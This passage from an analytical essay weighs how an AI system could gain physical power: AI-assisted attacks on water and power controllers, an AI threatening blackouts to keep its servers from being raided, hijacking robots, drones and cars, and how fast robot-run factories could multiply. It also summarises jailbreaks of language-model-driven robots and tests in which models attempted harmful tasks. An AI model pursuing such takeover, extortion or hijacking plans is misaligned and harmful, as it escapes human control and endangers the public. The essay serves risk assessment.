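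It is unclear how much AI contributed to these attacks. The AI-written scripts targeted a kind of device that played a key role in the water attacks, but suspected Iranian hackers had studied American infrastructure for years before they had AI help. The damage was also limited. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so even a hundred victims would be 0.2% of them.

### The obstacles that remain

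People who defend infrastructure have long relied on how few attackers understand it. Help Net Security points out that this knowledge takes years in an industry to acquire, and that attackers have generally not had the time. An expert told Sabin that in the past, attackers might have had to buy a device or study its manuals before they could do anything with it.

AI is eroding this protection. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* is about ordinary computer networks, but Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reports that Claude could help develop attacks on PLCs that water utilities use. An expert in TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* worries that AI can take in technical drawings and process manuals from public sources. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* describes a Dragos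 finding that human attackers were also learning in 2025, by mapping how infrastructure's controls act on the physical process, whereas earlier intruders had often broken in and waited.

A manual covers how a type of controller works, but not that the second pump at one particular station overheats in August or that the staff stopped trusting a certain gauge years ago. An AI system inside the network could learn some of these local details from maintenance records and months of sensor readings, and Frenos's co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that AI has no problem with patience. It still couldn't learn what nobody has written down or measured. That would matter most to an attacker who wants to keep a pump running, because stopping one takes little local knowledge.

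Segmentation only just worked in Monterrey, because the server that Claude found had a single password. Some plants have much weaker boundaries. Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, told Greig that many owners don't know their controllers are reachable from the internet, because an outside supplier set up the connection. John Strand, another security specialist, says in *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) that some plants run on decades-old equipment that their owners can neither replace easily nor cut off from the network without disrupting operations.

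Defenders who watch their networks have a better chance of stopping an attack. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test of AI agents on several simulated networks, found in June that the agents often failed in long chains of steps, fell for decoy systems and left warning signs when somebody was defending. Newer models have probably improved, as they did on Zero Energy. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models could do was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that trend. But Zero Energy had no defenders, so it can't show whether the newest models would have escaped notice.

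If an attack succeeds, people can still run the equipment by hand, as the Ukrainian companies did for months, but many operators could not do so for that long. The IT Nerd quotes an industry coalition's report citing a SANS survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. This figure is third-hand and reflects what respondents believe about their own employers, and an organisation that can't "fully" sustain its work may still manage most of it. Still, it suggests that many plants could cope with an outage like the Ukrainian ones but not with one that lasted a week.

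Repairing the damage could take much longer than the attack. According to *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), a POWER Magazine article by Siemens Energy, which has a commercial interest in the subject, AI can exploit a weakness in 15 minutes, while utilities need months to recover. Workers can switch a substation back on in one visit, but replacing a large transformer can take more than a year.

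AI would probably make the biggest difference by attacking many places at once. If breaking into each of America's 50,000 community water systems cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the total would be

50,000 × $168 = $8.4 million

The real cost could be very different, since water systems vary a lot and the Zero Energy price doesn't include any work on pumps. But copies of a model could attempt thousands of targets at once, which human teams with industrial expertise could never do.

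Simultaneous attacks would also strain the repair crews. Suppose a country has 300 crews and each needs three hours to reach and reset a substation. If an attack switched off 300 substations, the crews would finish in three hours. With 3,000 substations they would need 30 hours, and with 30,000 they would need more than twelve days, well past the point where most organisations in the survey expected trouble. The attacks in Ukraine are therefore a poor guide to how fast people would recover from a much larger attack.

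### Stopping a plant and running it

Sabin notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected commands, so even an unsuccessful attack might disrupt them. SANS similarly observes that a plant is in trouble if its operators' screens go down, wherever the malicious software is. These weaknesses help an attacker who wants to cause a breakdown, but they are a hazard for one who wants to use the plant, because a mistake may break the equipment they need.

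Running the plant also takes physical supplies and labour. Lorries deliver chlorine, and workers clean the filters, replace the pump seals and answer the telephone when a main bursts. An intruder with full control of the PLCs would still depend on the staff and suppliers to keep working. Once the staff knew about the intruder, they could switch the pumps to manual and unplug the network cable.

Stuxnet probably came closest to lasting control. It controlled the centrifuges' speed for months, but only because the plant's Iranian staff believed they were still in charge. They supplied the electricity and the uranium gas, and they replaced the machines it wore out. Stuxnet's designers also wanted damage, which is easier to get from unsuspecting staff than a useful product is. An AI system that secretly ran a factory for its own purposes would have to explain where the goods were going.

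US agencies reported in 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, had kept hidden access to some infrastructure companies' office networks for at least five years. The agencies said the group wanted to be ready to disrupt the companies' systems in a crisis. The companies still ran their own plants while the group had this access.

The tests and intrusions of 2026 caused a physical effect or a disruption at most. Booz Allen's models moved equipment in a laboratory, and the hackers in the summer temporarily changed water pressure. Nobody kept control of a plant after its owners found out. Proctor told Greig that the Siemens activity was the first half of an operation, and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". Proctor may be right about short outages, but the failed part of the 2016 attack suggests that the claim is wrong for lasting damage,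 and there is no evidence that it's right for keeping a plant running.

### Could a threat to the grid protect a headquarters?

Disruption could still help software keep control if people left its servers alone for fear of what it might do. Karnofsky suggested that an "AI headquarters" might survive by being dangerous to attack. Software with hidden access to a power grid could try this without building weapons, by threatening to black out a large region if anyone raided its site or cut the site's power.

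Software that causes a blackout still needs electricity for its own servers. By the earlier calculation, a headquarters running a million copies would draw about 80 megawatts. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so the site would use 20,000 litres an hour, or about 13 road tankers a day. Data centres usually store enough fuel for a day or two. After that, the software would depend on the society it had blacked out to deliver more. Some data centres have their own gas turbines, but a worker could cut off the gas by closing a valve on the supply pipe.

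The software could avoid part of this problem by attacking a grid that doesn't power its own servers. The eastern United States, the western United States and most of Texas have largely separate grids, so servers in Texas could keep running during a blackout in New York. The software could also spread its copies over several countries. But the Texan utility could still disconnect the site by hand. The software would have to rely on fear of what would happen in New York to prevent that, and the authorities would have to decide how much weight to give that fear.

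A rough formula helps here. Suppose the threatened blackout would do harm *H*. Let *p* be the chance of suffering it if people refuse the demand, and *q* the chance of suffering it anyway after they give in. Setting everything else aside, giving in makes sense only if the concession costs less than

(p − q) × H

With a $3 billion blackout, a *p* of 50% and a *q* of 30%, people should give up no more than $600 million. Colonial Pipeline paid because $4.4 million was little compared with its losses, and because it expected the criminals to take the money and leave. A headquarters would stay, giving the software time to find more targets and make a larger demand, which raises *q* and makes the bargain worse.

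The value of *p* would also change over time. Unlike a missile in its owner's silo, a hacked controller is on the victim's premises. After a threat, the grid's operators would know to look for intruders, cut remote connections and send crews to the important substations. The software might have to cause a small blackout to show that its threat was serious, which would give investigators something to trace. Carrying out the full attack would use up much of the software's access and leave it with less to threaten with.

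However, the operators could never be sure that they had found every intrusion. After Volt Typhoon's five years of hidden access, few would promise a minister that the network was clean. A threat against thousands of utilities at once would make *H* enormous, so even a modest difference between *p* and *q* could justify a large concession. Governments have also tolerated dangerous neighbours for decades when the alternative looked worse.

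A threat might plausibly delay a raid for days or weeks, or longer if the threatened harm was great enough and the intruders were hard to find. To turn that delay into lasting control, the software would need electricity, fuel and repairs that people couldn't withhold. Hacking into a grid doesn't provide any of these, so the software would also need either loyal workers or machines that could do the work.

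## Can software use robots that already exist?

Millions of machines that move things are already in homes, warehouses, factories and streets. To use one, an AI system would have to control it, so that it followed the system's instructions instead of the owner's, and the machine would have to be able to do something useful. Often only one of these conditions is met. In May 2024, someone took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American homes, drove them around and shouted racial slurs through their speakers. The intruder controlled the machines but could do little with them except frighten the families.

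### Getting command

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, RAND, 2025) argues that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Many robots share the same software, so one weakness could give an intruder access to a whole fleet. Until now, an intruder who got into thousands of robots would have struggled to direct them all. A sufficiently general AI could give each robot its own intelligent controller, making each one like a disloyal employee already inside the building. In the paper's example, hijacked machines attack fuel stores around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while driverless vehicles block the roads.

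Vermeer and colleagues describe this as possible but don't predict it. They worry most about robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing to run a very capable AI. Few robots today have all three. They think existing security practices, "if properly applied", could deal with the risks in most settings. For example, robots could accept new software only while plugged into an authorised charging station, and manufacturers could give them no more strength, reach or computing power than their job requires.

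Manufacturers don't always apply those practices. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, of the robot-security company Alias Robotics, took apart a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) reports that the robot encrypted its settings with keys that never changed, so he could read some of the protected files. The robot also stayed connected to outside servers and sent them sound, images and movement data without asking its owner. Mayoral-Vilches then ran an AI agent on the G1 that mapped the manufacturer's servers and prepared an attack on them.

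This involved one robot in the researcher's possession, and he did not take over anyone else's. But the G1 has the permanent connection and remote updates that RAND's argument requires. In the same month, researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let a nearby intruder take full control of several Unitree models. An infected robot could then infect others within wireless range. Mayoral-Vilches found no record of a major attack on humanoids by September 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because most humanoids were then in small pilot projects and attackers had little to gain.

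If a robot takes instructions in ordinary language, an attacker may also be able to word instructions that get past its safeguards. Penn Engineering's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* describes 2024 experiments on a Unitree Go2 robot dog, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot that used ChatGPT, and a self-driving simulator. Within days, the researchers' attack program got past the safeguards of all three, with a 100% success rate.

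The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez later worked with American colleagues on similar tests. Barez's *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) reports that the robots easily rejected openly violent commands, but that other text prompts led a commercial robot dog to pick out crowds as the best places for an explosive device. Barez gives no success rate for this trial, which showed that the safeguards against a dangerous plan could fail, but not that a robot could carry out an attack. An attacker may not need to address the robot directly, because some AI systems treat words on signs and posters as instructions, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026).

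By September 2026, Robocurve, an independent testing group, had put three AI models in charge of a real pair of tabletop robot arms and asked them to do five dangerous things, such as stabbing a baby doll or pushing a screwdriver into a toaster. Downing (2026) reports in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* that the testers used no tricks to get around the safeguards. The models openly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and Popular AI (2026) notes in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* that 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task.

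These experiments are better evidence about human misuse than about an AI takeover. A system that had broken into a robot could replace the robot's model with its own, so better refusals would be no protection. The robot's security would depend on its passwords, update keys and network. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, call for several layers of safeguards that take the robot's surroundings into account. Barez and his co-authors recommend protections that don't rely on the model's judgement, and Barez wants a physical emergency brake that works even when the AI is wrong. A brake wired separately from the robot's computer would also work against a hijacker.

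An intruder who gained control of a robot would still have to maintain that control. If the AI ran on distant servers, the owner could stop the robot by switching off the wireless network, which is why Vermeer and colleagues emphasize onboard computing. A G1's optional computer is rated at about 10¹⁴ simple operations per second, the same as Karnofsky's figure for running one copy of a human-level system, but its memory is far too small for today's largest models. A seized G1 would therefore have to stay connected or use a smaller model, which might follow a plan that a larger one had sent before the connection failed.

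Cutting the connection might also leave the owners unable to reach the robot remotely. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab on the safety of such machines, point out that shutting down a fleet could require visiting many warehouses, hospitals and homes.

### What robots can do in late 2026

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs. But this figure combines the abilities of many different machines, most of which can do their tasks only in limited settings, such as an assembly line designed around them. Robots can do more of the work in driving and warehouse jobs than in nursing and general repair, where they can do little even in highly controlled surroundings.

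Robots are also cheaper than people for only 0.3% of job tasks. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) gives welding as an example in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*. A robot with a camera can weld, but the job also includes moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking the result, and automating all of it would cost about five times as much as employing a person.

High robot prices would limit even an AI system that stole its robots, because it could steal only what people had already bought. People have little reason to buy robots for work that human workers do more cheaply, so high prices leave fewer capable robots to steal.

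In 2026, a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human world record. A year earlier, the winning robot had needed more than two and a half hours. But as Barez notes, the 2026 robot had its own lane, followed a track that people had mapped in advance, and had a support crew behind it.

Factory work is a better guide to reliability. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant. The robots did useful work on a real production line, but they repeated one task at a fixed station, and the numbers come from Figure itself. A robot that can do this for months may still be unable to do less repetitive jobs, such as clearing a blocked drain.

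A hijacker would also need to work out how to operate unfamiliar machines, and AI models have become much better at this. In Anthropic's original Project Fetch, in August 2025, two teams of employees who weren't robotics experts tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic found that the one team allowed to use Claude finished more tasks and was faster on average. Claude couldn't do the job alone at the time because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

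Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the programming tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help:

| Who did the programming | Four tasks that both teams finished | All five tasks compared |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | Did not finish |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds |

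The five tasks included reading the dog's camera and distance sensor and recognising the ball. Opus 4.7 failed at a separate task, getting the dog to fetch the ball autonomously, as the human teams had. The model could get the dog behind the ball but couldn't control it precisely enough to knock the ball back. A researcher with more robotics experience did program the dog to fetch the ball, so its hardware was capable of the task.

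Ilie and colleagues also didn't test the low-level control that turns a command such as "walk forward" into leg movements. The model didn't have to gain control of the dog, since a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved the model's commands. Still, in less than a year, models went from failing to connect to an unfamiliar robot to doing it in a few minutes.

Common standards will make this easier still. Running many kinds of machine at once has been difficult, but it may soon take little effort. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a shared way for AI agents to operate laboratory and factory equipment. The standard works with any device that has a programmable interface, and Anthropic says it cuts the time needed to connect devices from weeks or months to hours or minutes.

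Models still misread their surroundings. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when given only a written description of the scenario. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same scenario, they often failed to understand what was around them, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. But a system that makes this kind of mistake in a kitchen would also make mistakes when using robots for its own purposes.

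### Hands or control software?

Roboticists disagree about whether robots' bodies or their control software hold them back more. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, argued in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that human skill depends on touch. He cites an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while most robot hands sense very little. Brooks doesn't think companies can fix this by training robots on videos of people at work, because a video doesn't record what the hands feel.

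People on the other side point to what simple grippers can do under good control. In 2023, Tony Zhao and colleagues at Stanford built a cheap pair of robot arms with two-fingered grippers, which a person steered by moving a matching pair of arms. The operators could thread a cable tie and slot a battery into a remote control, although they couldn't feel what the grippers touched. The hardware was therefore good enough for some delicate jobs when a person controlled it.

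Robocurve tested AI models on dangerous tasks using the same robot arms, so the differences in their results must come from the software. *GPT-6 伤人实测曝光* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, gives the results for 100 trials per model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the task in 97 of them and succeeded in 62% of those attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 attempted it in 80 and succeeded in 34, or about 43% of its attempts. MolmoAct2, an open model built for robots, never refused but succeeded in only 6 trials. Y Combinator, a startup investor, published an earlier Robocurve finding that Claude Fable 5 sometimes beat MolmoAct2 at simple tasks.

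Better control clearly helps a lot, at least with coarse movements such as pushing and placing. Brooks's objection is about finer work, which these tests barely cover. The person in his match experiment was much slower but still had a lifetime of experience of what a match feels like, so the result can be read both ways. Alt and colleagues doubt that "robotics" is a single problem that anyone could solve, because different physical jobs need different abilities. They also report that models trained on large collections of robot data still fail at manipulation tasks they haven't seen before, although some newer ones work well in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms.

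Whether control or touch is the main limit matters for hijacking, because an intruder can change a robot's software from anywhere but can't fit it with better touch sensors. If control is the main limit, every robot already sold will become more useful to a hijacker as AI models improve. If touch is the main limit, those robots will remain clumsy however good their software gets, and the hijacker will have to wait for people to buy better ones. The evidence so far suggests that control is the main limit for simple jobs. Brooks's argument about touch is much stronger for repairs, where a worker may have to feel whether a hidden screw has caught its thread.

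### Drones, vehicles and warehouse machines

A hijacker might do better with machines that have no hands, such as drones, driverless vehicles and warehouse robots. These greatly outnumber humanoids and are more capable within their narrow jobs.

Small drones can reach places that people on the ground can't, and armies have used them to do a lot of damage. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with 117 drones that had been hidden in lorries and driven deep into the country. Ukrainian officials said the preparation took a year and a half. People assembled the drones, fitted the explosives and got the lorries into position. A stolen camera drone comes without explosives, so an AI system planning an attack like this would still need human proxies.

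AI models can't yet fly drones indoors as well as software written with human help can. Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, run with Andon Labs, tested whether 15 models could make a drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. The testers divided the job into five parts and set a standard for each, using software that people and coding agents had written together. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met the standard at least once on four parts, but its average result met it on only three. It couldn't build an accurate map of the office from video, and in a real flight it steered the drone into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. However, once the drone could see the right person, Fable 5 followed them better than the software that set the standard.

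The test used slow drones and a single floor plan, so it doesn't show how well the models would do outdoors or in a crowd. A hijacker could also use a drone's existing autopilot, which might be good enough for flying across open ground.

Driverless cars can already handle busy streets, though they too depend on people. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. With the traffic lights out, the cars sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed, faster than the staff could answer them. The stopped cars obstructed traffic, which shows how easily a fleet can cause disruption. But nobody had attacked the taxis, and the event also shows that a blackout could disable a fleet that an AI system was trying to use.

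Warehouses have the most robots in one place. Amazon alone had more than a million by July 2025. Many carry shelves across a specially prepared flat floor and would be almost useless outside the building. A hijacker could stop deliveries or send goods to the wrong address, but could hardly use the robots to build anything. For this reason, Vermeer and colleagues consider specialised robots less dangerous than general-purpose ones.

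### How far would a seized fleet get?

Even a capable fleet soon needs recharging. On one charge, a G1 runs for about two hours, a small camera drone for roughly half an hour, and an electric car for several hours. Many warehouse robots and vacuum cleaners return to their chargers by themselves, and the Walker S2, a humanoid from the Chinese company UBTech, can change its own battery. These machines can keep going as long as the building has power, which the fleet can't supply.

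Breakdowns take longer to have an effect but are harder to get around. Suppose an AI system seized 10,000 humanoids that each worked ten hours a day and broke down on average once every 500 hours. The 500 hours is only an assumption. If nobody repaired the robots, the number still working after *t* hours of use would be

N(t) = 10,000 × e^(−t/500)

After 30 days, about 5,500 robots would still work, and after 90 days about 1,650. The AI system could repair some with parts from others, but robots of the same model tend to fail in the same places. Figure found that the forearm broke most often on its humanoids at BMW, so broken ones would supply few working forearms, the part most needed for repairs.

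A seized fleet could therefore reach the two lowest levels of physical leverage before it needed charging or repair. A single robot could produce a physical effect immediately, and a few hundred cars could cause serious disruption by stopping on the right bridges at rush hour. One charge might also be enough to help another route to physical power. For example, a robot in a server room could plug in a cable or carry out a disk, which remote hacking could not do.

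Humanoid robots might hold a building for an afternoon, or for weeks if the power stayed on and nobody tried to retake it. To hold it longer, the AI system would need replacement parts and something able to fit them, and general repair is one of the jobs robots do worst. Self-sufficiency is even further off, because the robots would also have to make the parts.

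## How fast could AI-run factories produce more robots?

A stolen fleet of robots shrinks as they break, but factories could replace them and add more. If robots did all the work in those factories, each batch could help build the next. Several researchers think the number of robots would then double in about a year at first, and much faster later. They all assume that AI can already do people's mental work and that robots are skilled enough to replace manual workers. Neither is true yet, and companies made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

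### Three stages

The best-known account of this loop is *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Davidson and Hadshar present as a rough research note. They expect the loop to start after AI has automated most mental work, and to run more slowly than AI progress. Once a company has trained a model, it can run millions of copies immediately, but millions of robots would take years to build. Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages.

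In the first stage, people still do the physical work and AI directs them. In the second, robots and other machines replace the workers, and factories can make more factories without human labour. The network of factories would reproduce as a whole, with plants making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, rather than each robot copying itself. In the third stage, the machines shrink, because small things are generally quicker to build than large ones, and eventually become a form of nanotechnology.

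### A tenfold gain from directed workers?

AI-directed human labour needs no new robots, so it could begin as soon as AI is good enough at planning and people agree to take part. An AI system would guide each person in real time, as Agent-5 does with factory workers in *AI 2027*. It could also use recordings from the workers' phones to reorganise the factory and coordinate many crews on one project.

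Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors, each of which is open to question. Individual workers become twice as productive, better-run organisations triple output, and the number of manual workers doubles as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over. That gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round to about 10.

The first comes from studies of how much output varies between workers in the same firm. If performance follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, or about one in 740, produces 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. AI would have to bring nearly everyone up to that level, although some of the difference presumably comes from strength and practice, which workers can't get from instructions through an earpiece. A commenter on the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* relays David Manheim's objection that real differences between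 workers have a fat tail, so the best may be many times better than the average and the factor of two may be far too low. That seems more plausible for salespeople or researchers than for bricklayers, whose speed is physically limited.

The factor of three for better-run firms looks weaker. Davidson and Hadshar draw on studies in which firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, examined similar data in the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. If productivity follows a bell curve, a plant two standard deviations above the mean would get roughly 80 or 90% more, near the bottom of Davidson and Hadshar's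 range. Binder also concludes that AI could close only about a third of the gap between good and bad plants, the part due to management, research, information technology and workers' education. The rest is due to factors such as location, pricing and errors in the data. Closing a third of the 50% gap would multiply the average plant's output by about 1.2.

The first two factors also overlap, because well-run firms may do well partly by employing the best workers.

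Doubling the number of manual workers would double output only if they also had twice the machines and materials. A night shift could use the same machines, but it would still need more steel and electricity. Suppose, cautiously, that workers improve by a factor of 1.5 and firms by 1.2, and that the extra workers raise output by half. The total is then

1.5 × 1.2 × 1.5 = 2.7

That is well short of a tenfold increase, but nearly tripling a country's factory output with its existing workers would still be extraordinary. The gain would come only once, because people, unlike robots, can't be manufactured. It would also depend on workers' consent, and Lee doubted that they would put up with cameras and constant instructions. Davidson and Hadshar themselves say that people might lose some of their freedom in exchange for the extra output.

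### Two estimates of a one-year doubling

The second stage has no such natural stopping point, because robots can build more robot workers. Its speed is usually expressed as the robot doubling time, which is how long it takes for the number of robots to double. Davidson and Hadshar report that the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. They use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if factories needed no human labour.

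Their first estimate compares what factories are worth with what they produce. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, and all of that value takes the form of new equipment, a second factory could exist after a year. "Value added" here means the value of a factory's output minus the materials and services it buys. So, roughly,

doubling time = value of the capital ÷ value added per year

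The paper prints this fraction upside down, which would give a rate of growth instead of a time. It also puts the totals for American manufacturing at $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added, when both should be in trillions. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025) gives value added of $2,684.5 billion for 2022. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reprints data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives fixed assets of $5,464.2 billion for the same year. Dividing one by the other gives

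5,464.2 ÷ 2,684.5 ≈ 2.04 years

The misprints are therefore harmless, and the two-year result survives the check.

The formula leaves out compounding, since new machines would start making more machines before the two years were up. With continuous reinvestment, the doubling time would be about 1.4 years. But machines also wear out. If a tenth of the capital needed replacing each year, the doubling time would rise to about 1.8 years, so two years is a reasonable starting point.

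Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year doubling time. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which they consider a small problem. Their formula also ignores wages, which are very roughly half the cost of producing equipment, but they expect automated factories to make up for this by running day and night. Finally, they think superhuman management could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to between six months and one year.

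So the one-year figure depends on AI getting at least twice as much output from the same equipment. The evidence for that gain is largely the same spread between firms that looked like doubtful evidence in the first stage, and Binder found that closing the gap between plants speeds up growth only modestly. Without that gain, the first method gives about two years.

The second estimate asks how long a robot would take to earn its own price. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that a robot could work three times as many hours and be twice as productive per hour, so it would earn $240,000. They put the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000. The paper prints this fraction upside down too, but the right way up it gives

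$100,000 ÷ $240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or five months

They accept that a doubling time of five months is too short, mainly because of the cost of factories. A robot's price today includes only a small part of that cost, since the owner spreads it over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, most factories would be new, and each would have to pay for itself in about a year. The factory cost per robot would then rise tenfold, or fivefold if doubling took two years. A robot earns almost five times as much in two years as in five months (the paper's figure is six), so the extra earnings would roughly cover the extra cost.

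Building quickly also costs more, and doubling the number of robots in five months would require builders to finish new factories in weeks. These two problems lengthen the estimated doubling time to one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar then shorten it to about a year or less, assuming that half the cost of making a robot pays for human mental work that AI could do almost for free.

They trust this second method less than the first, with good reason, because the time a robot takes to pay for itself differs from the time the robot population takes to double. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a $30,000 robot that replaces workers paid $30 an hour earns back its price in about six weeks, yet the automated economy takes about a year to double. Robots are only a small part of what that economy has to build, along with power stations, steelworks and machine tools. A robot's earnings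 can buy parts such as gearboxes only once they have been made.

### Counting the mines and power stations

Binder's own method deals with this problem by using input-output tables, which are official accounts of what each industry buys from every other. The tables cover 398 sectors. A steelworks, for example, needs ore, coal and electricity, while a machine builder needs steel and electronics. Binder adds how much equipment each sector needs and how fast it wears out, then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory behind this calculation.

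A growth rate of *g* per year gives a doubling time of 0.69 ÷ *g*. For factories that run around the clock with normal stops for maintenance, Binder adds the costs one at a time:

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Plus dearer mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
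| Plus delays in building and installation | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Plus consumption by people | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

This supports the estimate of one to two years, though it isn't wholly independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting their first method, and Binder's series builds on Arnscheidt's earlier work. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) also found across the economic models they reviewed that fully automating production would sharply raise growth, because machines could then reproduce themselves.

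The table describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries, whereas today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the United States as it is and keeps people's consumption at its present level. With realistic building delays, energy production first doubles in about four years, then doubles again in roughly half that time. The robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year if factories run around the clock. For several years after full automation, the economy as a whole would therefore grow much more slowly than the one-year figure suggests.

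Binder also thinks production methods would change in ways that speed up growth. Factories without people don't need offices, canteens or driver's cabs. Owners would also choose cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine built to last 30 years would spend most of its life as a tiny part of a much larger economy. Some old methods might return if robot labour cost almost nothing. A 1947 steel mill, for example, needed less machinery than a modern one but many more workers. With such changes, Binder's central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

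The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that forecasts of this kind, including earlier ones by Davidson, rest on a "knife edge". Suppose output is proportional to *K*^α, where *K* is the amount of capital. Growth never slows if α is exactly 1, because doubling the capital then doubles the output. If α is even slightly below 1, each addition of capital adds a little less output than the last, and growth eventually slows.

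This is right about the very long run but matters less for the first few doublings. After five doublings, the growth rate would still be 84% of its initial value with an α of 0.95, and half with an α of 0.8. In either case there would be 32 times as much capital by then, so the slowdown would do little to ease concerns about who controls the machines.

### How much faster could it get?

Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double faster and faster as manufacturers learn to make them more cheaply. If each robot takes half as much work to make, the same factories can produce robots twice as fast. They guess, based on the history of other industries, that the work per robot will halve after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

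Take three doublings and a starting time of one year. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, the next three take nine months, and so on. The sum is

3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 6 years

The formula gives infinitely many robots after six years, so it must fail before then. Davidson and Hadshar cap the number by the available energy. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoids as efficient as human bodies, about a billion times the number built so far. By the time there were that many, the doubling time would have fallen to a few days on their slowest assumption, a few hours on the middle one, and less than a second on the fastest. Nobody could build a robot in less than a second, which shows how unreliable it is to extrapolate over nine orders of magnitude. They add that some other kind of capital, such as factories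 or infrastructure, might improve more slowly than robots and limit growth.

*The Industrial Explosion* also compares robot factories to fruit flies, which have brains and can double their numbers in days. A fairly complex machine that reproduces this quickly is therefore physically possible. One reader of the paper doubted that evolution had found the fastest possible speed, and thought a superintelligence could do better. But fruit flies eat fruit, which already contains most of the chemicals they need, whereas a robot factory has to start from ore.

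Smaller machines might be a less exotic way to speed up production. An engineer commenting on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that a self-copying machine shop at one-fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks, because many industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale. Most of its output would go into copying itself, and a small part would make full-sized goods. The engineer acknowledged that ovens and electric motors are exceptions. This is a rough calculation by one person, but the approach doesn't require placing single atoms, the step that titotal thought would probably keep nanofactories from working for decades.

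### What gears and factories allow

These estimates are based on money or broad industrial sectors. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an Epoch AI report from April, instead counts factories and parts. It estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that yearly output had been doubling every six months. Output of four-legged robots was about 81,000 and had been doubling every ten months. Output of robotic arms, a much older industry, was about 570,000 but had been doubling only about every eight years.

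These figures are for yearly output, whereas Davidson and Hadshar's are for the total number of robots. If output keeps doubling at a steady pace, the total soon doubles at about the same pace, so the two sets of figures are comparable over several years.

Denain and Rivière don't expect the six-month trend to be reliable, because it is easy to double a very small number. Suppose it continued anyway. Output after *t* years would be 16,000 × 2^(2t), and it would reach 500,000 a year when

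t = ½ × log₂(500,000 ÷ 16,000) ≈ 2.5 years

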